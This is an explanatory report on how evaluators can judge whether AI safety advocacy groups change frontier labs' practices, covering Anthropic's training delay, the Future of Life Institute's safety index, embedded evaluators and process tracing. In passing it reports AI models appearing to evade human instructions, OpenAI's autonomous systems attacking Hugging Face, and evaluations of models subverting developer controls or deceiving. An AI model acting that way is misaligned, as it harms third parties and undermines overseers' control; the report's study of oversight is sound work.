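# Measuring whether an AI safety advocacy organization changes what frontier labs do

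## What does it mean to change what a lab does?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each lab decides how to train its models, which dangers to test them for, how well to guard them against theft and when to release them. The law leaves many of these decisions to the labs. Outside organizations try to influence them because they believe careless decisions could lead to severe harm, for instance if a model helped someone build a biological weapon or its developers lost control of it.

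These organizations do different kinds of work. Campaigners such as PauseAI protest and petition. Raters grade the labs against each other, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Evaluators test models or inspect a lab's safety work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, also proposed responsible scaling policies, which tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of model capability. Policy designers write detailed plans for labs or governments to adopt. One of them, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Conveners bring lab staff, officials and researchers together to seek agreement. Many organizations do more than one of these jobs.

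*Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey et al., 2017) distinguishes the target group, which has the power to make a change, from the beneficiaries, who gain from it. In AI safety advocacy, the target group is a few frontier labs and the beneficiaries are nearly everyone.

An advocacy organization can influence a lab most directly by persuading someone who works there. It can also work through people whose goodwill the lab needs. A bad grade or a hostile news story hurts the lab's reputation, customers can switch to another company, and investors can ask about risks to their money. Legislators can require what the organization asked for, and a lab that expects them to may make the change before they do.

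A lab may also change a practice to compete for staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Amodei has an interest in this account, and he names no cases in the passage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which gives the rival a false impression of how much recruits care. The rival might still change its practice as a result.

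How an advocacy organization tries to influence a lab affects how that influence should be measured. *The effectiveness of measuring influence* (Tsui, 2013) sorts influencing work into evidence and advice; campaigning; lobbying and negotiation; and soft power, and concludes that each needs its own method of evaluation.

### From activity to effect on risk

The path from an organization's work to a reduction in risk has five steps: activity, output, written policy, practice, and effect on risk. Suppose a nonprofit wants labs to test new models for dangerous abilities before staff use them internally, not only in the weeks before public release.

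An advocacy organization's activities are the things it does to change what a lab does, such as writing a proposal about testing, briefing the lab's researchers, or placing an article. These can all fail, for example because nobody at the lab reads the proposal or because the people who read it have no say over testing.

An output is something visible that the activity produces, such as a meeting, a signature or a pledge. A lab might send two people to a workshop and sign a statement that early testing is good practice. If the statement includes no specific tests or dates, the lab can carry on as before.

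The next step is policy on paper. The lab writes early testing into its safety framework, which is its published policy on testing models for severe risks and on the safeguards that follow. Strictly speaking, a published policy is also an output, but it gets its own step because the lab is setting a rule for itself. The rule may not change what the lab does. A phrase like "where feasible" can make it meaningless, the lab may already have been testing early for a year, or managers may ignore it when a launch is near.

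A lab's practice is what it does, regardless of what its documents say. Its testing of models before staff use them has changed if the testing team gets a model before other staff do, with enough time and computing power to test it properly, and if someone in charge would hold the model back after a bad result. If the team tests an early version much weaker than the one staff later use, little has changed except when the tests happen.

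Even thorough early testing affects risk only if it reveals a danger the lab would otherwise have missed or found late, and the lab then acts on it. The tests may be poor at detecting the dangerous ability. The bigger danger may come from something else, such as weak security that lets a foreign state steal the model. Or a rival may release an equally dangerous model a month later.

Labs do not always take the steps in order, and they can change practice without announcing it. Advocacy organizations tend to report on the early steps, where numbers are easy to get. Tsui described a complaint among evaluators that preferring quantitative metrics leads people to focus on activities and outputs, which are poor evidence of impact.

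Naeve and colleagues drew a similar chain for advocacy aimed at governments and listed its assumptions: that the message reaches the right people, that leaders are in some way accountable to the public, and that the policy works once someone implements it. The assumption about accountability is the weakest when the target is a company, because a lab answers to its customers and shareholders, and to the public only indirectly.

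### A six-week delay and two or three days

Anthropic's delay of a training run illustrates the gap between a change in practice and its effect on risk. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gave two main reasons. Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how far its behavior accords with human values and intentions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)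 reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

The delay came with other changes in practice, listed in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

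Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the delay's effect on the race between labs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead estimated how far the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the project's model of AI progress gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic held back one training run and continued its research in the meantime.

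Other measures have larger estimated effects. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same project's model on waiting periods like Anthropic's. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimated the effect of a cap on the computing power labs devote to capabilities research. The milestones differ, so the rows below give orders of magnitude, not an exact ranking. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

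| Measure | Milestone | Modeled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
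| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project, which wants a much larger slowdown in AI development than Anthropic does. When other people rerun its model, they do not test its assumptions. A date is also an imperfect measure of risk. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work. If that work makes the weights much harder to steal, risk could fall substantially while the date hardly moves, and the figure of 2 to 3 days would not capture that reduction. Still, the case shows that a lab can make a real and costly change in practice whose modeled effect is small.

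### Counterfactuals and kinds of effect

Whether an outside organization caused the delay depends on the counterfactual, which is what the lab would have done if the organization had not acted. If Y₁ is what the lab did and Y₀ is the counterfactual, the organization's effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Only Y₁ happens, so an evaluator has to infer Y₀ from other evidence.

Attribution is the claim that a change, or a stated share of it, would not have happened without a given organization. Contribution is the weaker claim that the organization was one of several causes of the change. Naeve and colleagues found that most advocacy organizations recognize they may not be solely responsible for an outcome, and frequently try to show only contribution. That is usually the more honest claim, but it can be very easy to make, since a group that added one signature to a letter has contributed something. A contribution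 claim is informative when it includes what the organization did and what would have been missing without it.

The size of the effect also matters. If a campaign had raised the probability of Anthropic's delay by ten percentage points (an invented figure), it would have shifted the expected arrival of dangerous capabilities by five to seven hours, based on Lifland's estimate.

An organization can make a difference in at least four ways. In the example of earlier testing:

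- It causes the change. Without it the lab would never have tested early.
- It brings the change forward. The lab would have started in 2028 anyway and starts in 2026. The effect is two years of earlier testing, which may be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on the models the lab trains in those years.
- It alters the content. The lab was going to test early regardless, but only for help with biological weapons, and the organization gets cyberattacks added to the list.
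- It prevents a reversal. The lab already tests early and would like to stop because a competitor is catching up, but it expects a public row and keeps going.

Preventing a reversal leaves no visible change, so an evaluator who looks only for changes will miss it. Naeve and colleagues say an evaluation can ask, among other questions, whether advocacy made a change happen sooner and whether it helped the change last.

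Content also needs separate examination, as Anthropic's 14-day wait illustrates. Lifland pointed out that the AI Futures Project had already written about such waiting periods, sometimes calling them "deployment lags". Anthropic may have taken the idea from there, both may have taken it from someone else, or each may have arrived at it independently. The resemblance is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish where Anthropic got the idea.

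### Why influence is hard to establish

Evaluators can't run a randomized trial on frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them and they watch each other closely. When a campaign targets thousands of people or hundreds of villages, an evaluator can assign it to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. Naeve and colleagues reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of which studied attempts to change the behavior of individuals or groups. None examined policy advocacy, which is more similar to advocacy aimed at labs.

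Most of what labs do is also secret. Under StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether anyone could tell Anthropic's pause from "safety-washing", since the company might just have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another commenter expected that a whistleblower would expose such a sham. Neither could confirm the delay, because that would have required Anthropic's earlier schedule and they had only an essay.

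Many actors were pushing before Anthropic announced its delay, so the order of events doesn't single out any one of them as the cause. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) recounts that watchdogs had urged the industry to slow down for years, and that pressure had mounted in recent months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. The AI Futures Project made its appeal in July. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that later that month, in an open letter, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In the weeks before the announcement, METR, which Anthropic had invited to study internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at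 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Larsen and Dean published their proposal twelve days before the announcement.

A lab may also change its practices because of a rival lab. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), by a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A campaign that was asking one of those competitors for the same change could easily mistake Anthropic's influence for its own.

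The counterfactual test also has problems when a change has several causes. Suppose two campaigns press a lab and either would have been enough. The lab would still have changed without one of them, so neither made a difference by itself, although together they did. If the lab needed both, each campaign can truthfully say that the change would not have happened without it, and giving each full credit would assign 200 percent of the credit for one change.

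Labs and advocates both benefit from accounts that flatter them. A lab would like to appear responsible by its own choice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported, though a one-day move in a newly listed stock can have many causes. Advocates need funders, and as Teles and Schmitt observed in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, plenty of groups will present themselves as the decisive force behind a success. Tsui found that organizations with a process for measuring their influence tend to concentrate on success stories. Sometimes the lab's and the advocate's accounts agree, because a lab loses nothing by thanking a friendly nonprofit, so an evaluator should not treat them as independent evidence.

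Finally, a lab may already have wanted the change. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and he says he has worked on AI risk since 2016. He even supports the request for earlier testing, since he wants a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. But he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about a pause. Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, while Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. An advocate who claims credit for the six weeks would therefore have to show that Anthropic would otherwise have started the run in November, with the same chief executive holding the same views. Outside critics may have helped form those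 views over the past ten years, but it would be very hard to attribute that influence to any one organization.

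## How can outsiders see a lab's practice?

Before asking who changed a lab's practice, an evaluator has to establish that it changed, using evidence of what the lab did before and after an organization acted. Labs publish a great deal about their safety work, but they write most of it themselves, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### From promises to inspection

Promises are the least direct evidence of what a lab does. A chief executive's pledge in an interview or a company's voluntary commitment shows only what the company wants outsiders to expect. Researchers can compare promises with public evidence, as a Stanford-led team did with the 2023 White House commitments, but the resulting scores depend on what the companies chose to publish.

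A safety framework gives outsiders more to check, but it often leaves out who decides. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that some labs' frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. A lab can also rewrite its framework, as four did when they weakened pledges to pause.

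System cards and risk reports are closer to practice because they cover work the lab has already done. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and test results, while a risk report gives the lab's broader argument about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. The lab chooses the results and the wording in both. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it made Anthropic sound surer than it was.

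An outside reviewer can get such a document changed. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version in line with the updated review. Anyone comparing the two versions of the report would see that the document had changed, but would need other evidence to know whether the research it describes had changed.

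In a survey, outsiders choose the questions, so a lab that avoids a subject leaves a visible gap. The Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions in April 2026, many of them about whistleblowing policies. Nobody checks the answers, though. The institute says it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

Incidents reveal how well a lab's safeguards worked in practice. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A lab that says only that outsiders test its models before release does not disclose this limitation. But labs can disclose only the incidents they notice,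 and they usually decide how much to disclose, so a lab that reports more incidents than its rivals may be more careless or may have better monitoring.

Court and securities filings are more trustworthy than blog posts in that companies face penalties for lying to judges or investors. But a lawsuit begins with one side's allegations, and a court may seal the internal documents that would settle them. Lawyers write securities filings for investors, who care more about lawsuits and spending than about which version of a model the testing team received.

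Current and former employees may know whether managers followed the rules during a particular launch, but they see only their part of the company. Some own its shares or left on bad terms, which could bias their accounts. Some have signed agreements not to criticize the company, and the index's reviewers faulted Meta for enforcing one.

Inspectors inside a lab get closest to its practice because they can compare what staff tell them with the company's records, though the lab can still restrict which records they see and what they publish. A source's reliability is separate from its closeness to practice, since a sworn filing may be more reliable than an employee's memory but contain nothing about the practice in question.

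### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, combines several of these kinds of evidence into grades. It published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, with evidence up to June 3. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs or lets outsiders run on its main models.
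- Current harms (9) includes scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the published policies.
- Existential safety (4) covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, signed commitments and positions on regulation.

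The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey answers into grading sheets and sent them to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

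| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
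| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Of the eight companies the institute graded in both editions, only Meta's grade rose. The grades for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same.

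The institute's most plausible claim to have influenced the companies is that it got some of them to answer its survey. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in Winter 2025, and five of nine in Summer 2026 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). The counterfactual is unusually clear, because no company would have answered the survey if the institute had not sent it.

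Survey participation rose from 43 to 63 percent and then fell to 56 percent. The fall came entirely from adding Mistral, which didn't answer. Of the eight companies in the previous edition, five answered, the same number as before. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one, so at least one other company must have started answering. A completed survey is an output and doesn't show that a company changed its practice. The institute could claim such a change if, say, its questions about whistleblowers led a company to adopt a whistleblowing policy and follow it.

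### The index as a measuring instrument

A small difference in score can change a lab's grade, so a changed grade doesn't necessarily mean the lab has become more or less safe. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. It would have kept its Winter grade if one of its six domain scores had been 0.12 higher, which is less than half the distance between neighboring grades. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed by more than 0.12.

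A company can also raise its score without changing how it trains, tests, secures or releases models. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's survey. Another gives credit for taking a political position by endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence development until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

xAI's grade shows how much this could matter. Suppose the reviewers had weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, and answering the survey had raised xAI from an F to an A on that indicator. Its domain score would have risen by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07, from 0.65 to 0.72. That would have turned its F into a D-. The reviewers may have given the survey much less weight, but since the institute fixes no weights, nobody outside can rule this out.

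Changes to the index can also move grades. The 2026 edition added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. If they lowered a company's score in that domain by a full letter grade, its overall score would fall by 0.17, even if its military work hadn't changed since the year before. The panel also gained a member, Robert Trager of Oxford University.

Ranks are even less stable. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the companies ranked fourth to seventh in Winter 2025 all had a D. Adding a company can also push others down, although Mistral, the company added this time, came last and so didn't push any down.

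Another reason for caution is that the institute campaigns for the kind of restraint it grades. Two of its reviewers also founded advocacy groups. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, founded Evitable. This doesn't make the grades wrong. A reviewer who is equally strict in every edition lowers the grades without creating a false trend, but reviewers who become more alarmed as models become more capable may grade the same practice lower than they did a year earlier.

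Still, the index has strengths many ratings lack. The institute carried 35 of the 37 indicators over from the previous edition and kept most of the panel. It names its reviewers and publishes the grading sheets and the companies' full survey answers, so readers can check the evidence behind a grade. It also asks companies about their financial ties to the outside evaluators they use.

The best way to use the index is therefore to ignore the overall grade and follow one indicator, such as outside testing before release, through each edition's grading sheets. This still leaves out some practices. The institute says it can't assess how much labs invest in protecting model weights from theft, for example, because they rarely disclose it. Researchers have studied how firms in other industries respond to ratings, but a change in this index's grade is poor evidence that a lab responded to it, because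 the grade can change when the lab's practice hasn't.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two labs agreed to let outsiders look at some of what the index can't cover. On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

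According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so they should depend less on Anthropic to select documents for them. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

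METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

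METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned that METR disagreed with the company on an important point, though they could not check all of METR's reasons.

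Counting redactions would be a poor way to measure openness. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was written for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. But the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal than colleagues with wider access.

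OpenAI's program is narrower. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's promise.

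The terms of outside access vary. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

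METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it has agreed on with OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

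Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will get no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report would therefore be of little use to an organization that had campaigned for safety tests before staff use a new model.

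In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Casual conversations can point assessors to problems they didn't know to look for. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

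Even limited inspection can provide evidence that published documents don't. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. But an inspector who sees one training run can't vouch for the others, particularly if the lab chose the run. Some inspectors also have a stake in whether a lab has changed. METR proposed responsible scaling policies and has also inspected Anthropic's systems, so anyone studying whether its ideas changed Anthropic has to rely partly on METR's own observations.

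### Coding a single practice

An evaluator can make these kinds of evidence comparable by picking one practice and giving each lab a code for it at a given date. The code records the strongest evidence available.

| Code | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Absent | A search finds no promise, description or observation of the practice |
| Promised | The lab has said publicly that it will do it |
| Documented | The lab describes having done it |
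| Observed once | An outsider with direct knowledge confirms one instance |
| Observed repeatedly | Outsiders with direct knowledge confirm it for several models or periods |

Outside testing before release is one example. In a post, OpenAI describes the kinds of outside testing it uses and how they have affected its release decisions, which is enough for "documented". In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists a predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among its publications. Because this evidence comes from the tester rather than from OpenAI, OpenAI reaches at least "observed once".

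A company that has only signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, would rate "promised" at most. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which doesn't necessarily mean testing each model before release.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, which includes six questions on outside testing before release. All three also got an F for risk assessment. If a search of their documents and of testers' publications also finds no evidence of outside testing, the code is "absent". This code describes only the public record, since someone may still be testing their models in private.

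An evaluator needs to define the practice exactly. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026, so an evaluator would code Anthropic as "observed repeatedly" for outside review of risk reports. Those reviews don't establish that outsiders test Anthropic's models before release. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, assessed a written report. An evaluator who treated the two practices as one would wrongly count the reviews as evidence of pre-release testing.

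The code also leaves out how good the testing is. Apollo Research notes that until recently outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. That is too late to catch a model that causes harm while staff use it internally. An evaluator should also record which version the testers received, how long they had, and whether a bad result could have delayed the release.

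A lab's codes can rise because outsiders see more, even if the lab does nothing new. If METR's staff confirm in 2027 that Anthropic tests models before employees use them, the company may already have been doing so for years. An organization that campaigned for such tests in 2026 would need evidence of when the tests began before it could claim influence.

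## How does process tracing test a claim of influence?

Once an evaluator has established that a lab's practice changed, process tracing can help show whether an outside organization contributed to the change. The method tests a causal claim within a single case by checking for the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. It needs no comparison group, which makes it attractive for studying frontier labs. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) explains the method through a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer, in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence. Naeve and colleagues suggested process tracing for assessing the overall effectiveness of advocacy, though they thought any single method was too limited.

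### From a claim to its predictions

Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen set out the steps in their 2013 book *Process-Tracing Methods*. Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle adapted them for evaluators in *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (Centre for Development Impact, 2015).

In a hypothetical case based on the earlier example, a nonprofit asks a lab to run safety tests before internal use. The lab starts running them some months later, and the nonprofit tells its funders that it changed the lab's practice.

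The evaluator first states the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "Without our request, the lab would not have started these tests in 2026" rather than the vague "We influenced the lab." The evaluator then breaks the path from the request to the tests into steps. Each step specifies who did what, and directly causes the next. Punton and Welle warn against leaps such as "training will lead to new policies being developed", and against steps the explanation doesn't need.

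Next, the evaluator lists rival explanations. The lab may have planned the tests already, or an internal incident may have frightened its managers. A competitor may have started testing early, or a large customer may have insisted on it. For every link, the evaluator writes down what each explanation predicts. Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating the charity's campaigns, tells evaluators to record both what they would expect to see if an explanation is true and what they would expect if it is false. For the invented lab, part of the list might look like this:

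| Link | The request led to the tests | The lab had already planned them | An incident prompted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request reaches someone with a say over testing | It arrives before the decision | It may arrive at any time | It may arrive at any time |
| That person argues for early tests | Messages repeat the request's arguments | Messages about early tests are older than the request | Messages cite the incident |
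| Managers approve the tests | They had set aside no money before the request | They had set aside money before the request | They approve soon after the incident |
| The testing team gets models first | Tests cover the dangers the request named | Tests follow the older plan | Tests concentrate on what went wrong |

Rival explanations can also both be true, as Sherry Zaks showed in work that Collier recommends in a 2019 addendum to his article. An incident might have persuaded the managers to test early, while the request gave them a ready-made plan. The evaluator should then treat the combination as a separate explanation, because choosing between the incident and the request would give one of them too much credit.

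The evaluator then gathers evidence, which Punton and Welle divide into four kinds: accounts, such as what people say in interviews; traces, which prove something just by existing; statistical patterns; and the sequence of events. A calendar entry showing that the lab's head of testing met the nonprofit is a trace. The head of testing's memory of the meeting is an account, which politeness or self-interest may bias.

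The evaluator then reports what the search found and what it didn't. A missing email counts against the claim only if the evaluator could look where it would have been, and labs rarely allow that. Advocates can limit the search too. Oxfam GB's protocol puts a campaign's effectiveness ahead of the evaluation's need for data, so evaluators may have to avoid questioning the people the campaign is trying to persuade. They must then record whom they did not approach and how much this weakens the findings.

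Punton and Welle conclude that the evidence for the whole explanation is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest links, because every link is necessary. It can be even weaker than that. If an evaluator is 90 percent sure of each of four independent links, the probability that all four hold is only 66 percent. But a broken link refutes only one route of influence. If the head of testing never saw the request, it may still have reached the lab's managers through a board member.

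### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera devised four tests for weighing a piece of evidence. Collier classified them by whether the evidence is necessary, so that the claim fails without it, and whether it is sufficient, so that finding it confirms the claim.

| Test | Example from the invented lab | If the evaluator finds it | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Lab staff attended the nonprofit's workshop that spring | The claim is slightly more plausible | The claim is slightly less plausible |
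| Hoop | Someone with a say over testing knew of the request before the lab decided | The claim survives, and rivals are somewhat weaker | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | The head of testing wrote to managers that the request was the reason to start | The claim is confirmed, and rivals are much weaker | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A complete log, in which staff must record the reason for every change in testing, names the request | The claim is confirmed, and rivals fail | The claim fails |

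Advocates often present straw-in-the-wind evidence as if it were smoking-gun evidence. A workshop, a friendly meeting and a public thank-you are all consistent with the organization having influenced a lab, but also with the lab having decided a year earlier. Several independent pieces of such evidence can still add up to a fairly strong case.

The same evidence can belong in different categories, depending on what the evaluator knows. In the Holmes story, the dead trainer had an unusual surgical knife. Collier treats it as a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are exceptionally odd things to carry, and as a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat odd. The same applies to wording shared by a request and a lab's policy. Anyone in the field might write "before internal deployment", so finding that phrase in both documents is weak evidence of influence, while a peculiar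 definition that the nonprofit invented would be much stronger evidence.

Collier notes that single doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, but an investigator can get a similar result by combining weaker tests. In his Sherlock Holmes example, hoop tests clear two suspects, which leaves the horse, and several straw-in-the-wind tests then suggest that it killed the victim with a kick. Elimination works well when the list of suspects is complete, but it is riskier at a frontier lab, where customers, officials, competitors and the lab's own staff may all have pushed for the same change without the evaluator knowing.

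### Putting numbers on the evidence

Evidence can be nearly necessary or almost sufficient, which the four categories do not capture. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, allows for such degrees:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, so a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Hoop evidence is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, and smoking-gun evidence is very unlikely to exist if the claim is false.

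Suppose the evaluator in the invented case begins with a 30 percent probability that the lab would not have started the tests in 2026 without the request. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change followed the request | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 40% |
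| A staff member says the request mattered | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 52% |
| The lab's internal draft copies the nonprofit's wording | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 90% |
| *Instead:* the evaluator searches the draft and the wording is absent | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 41% |

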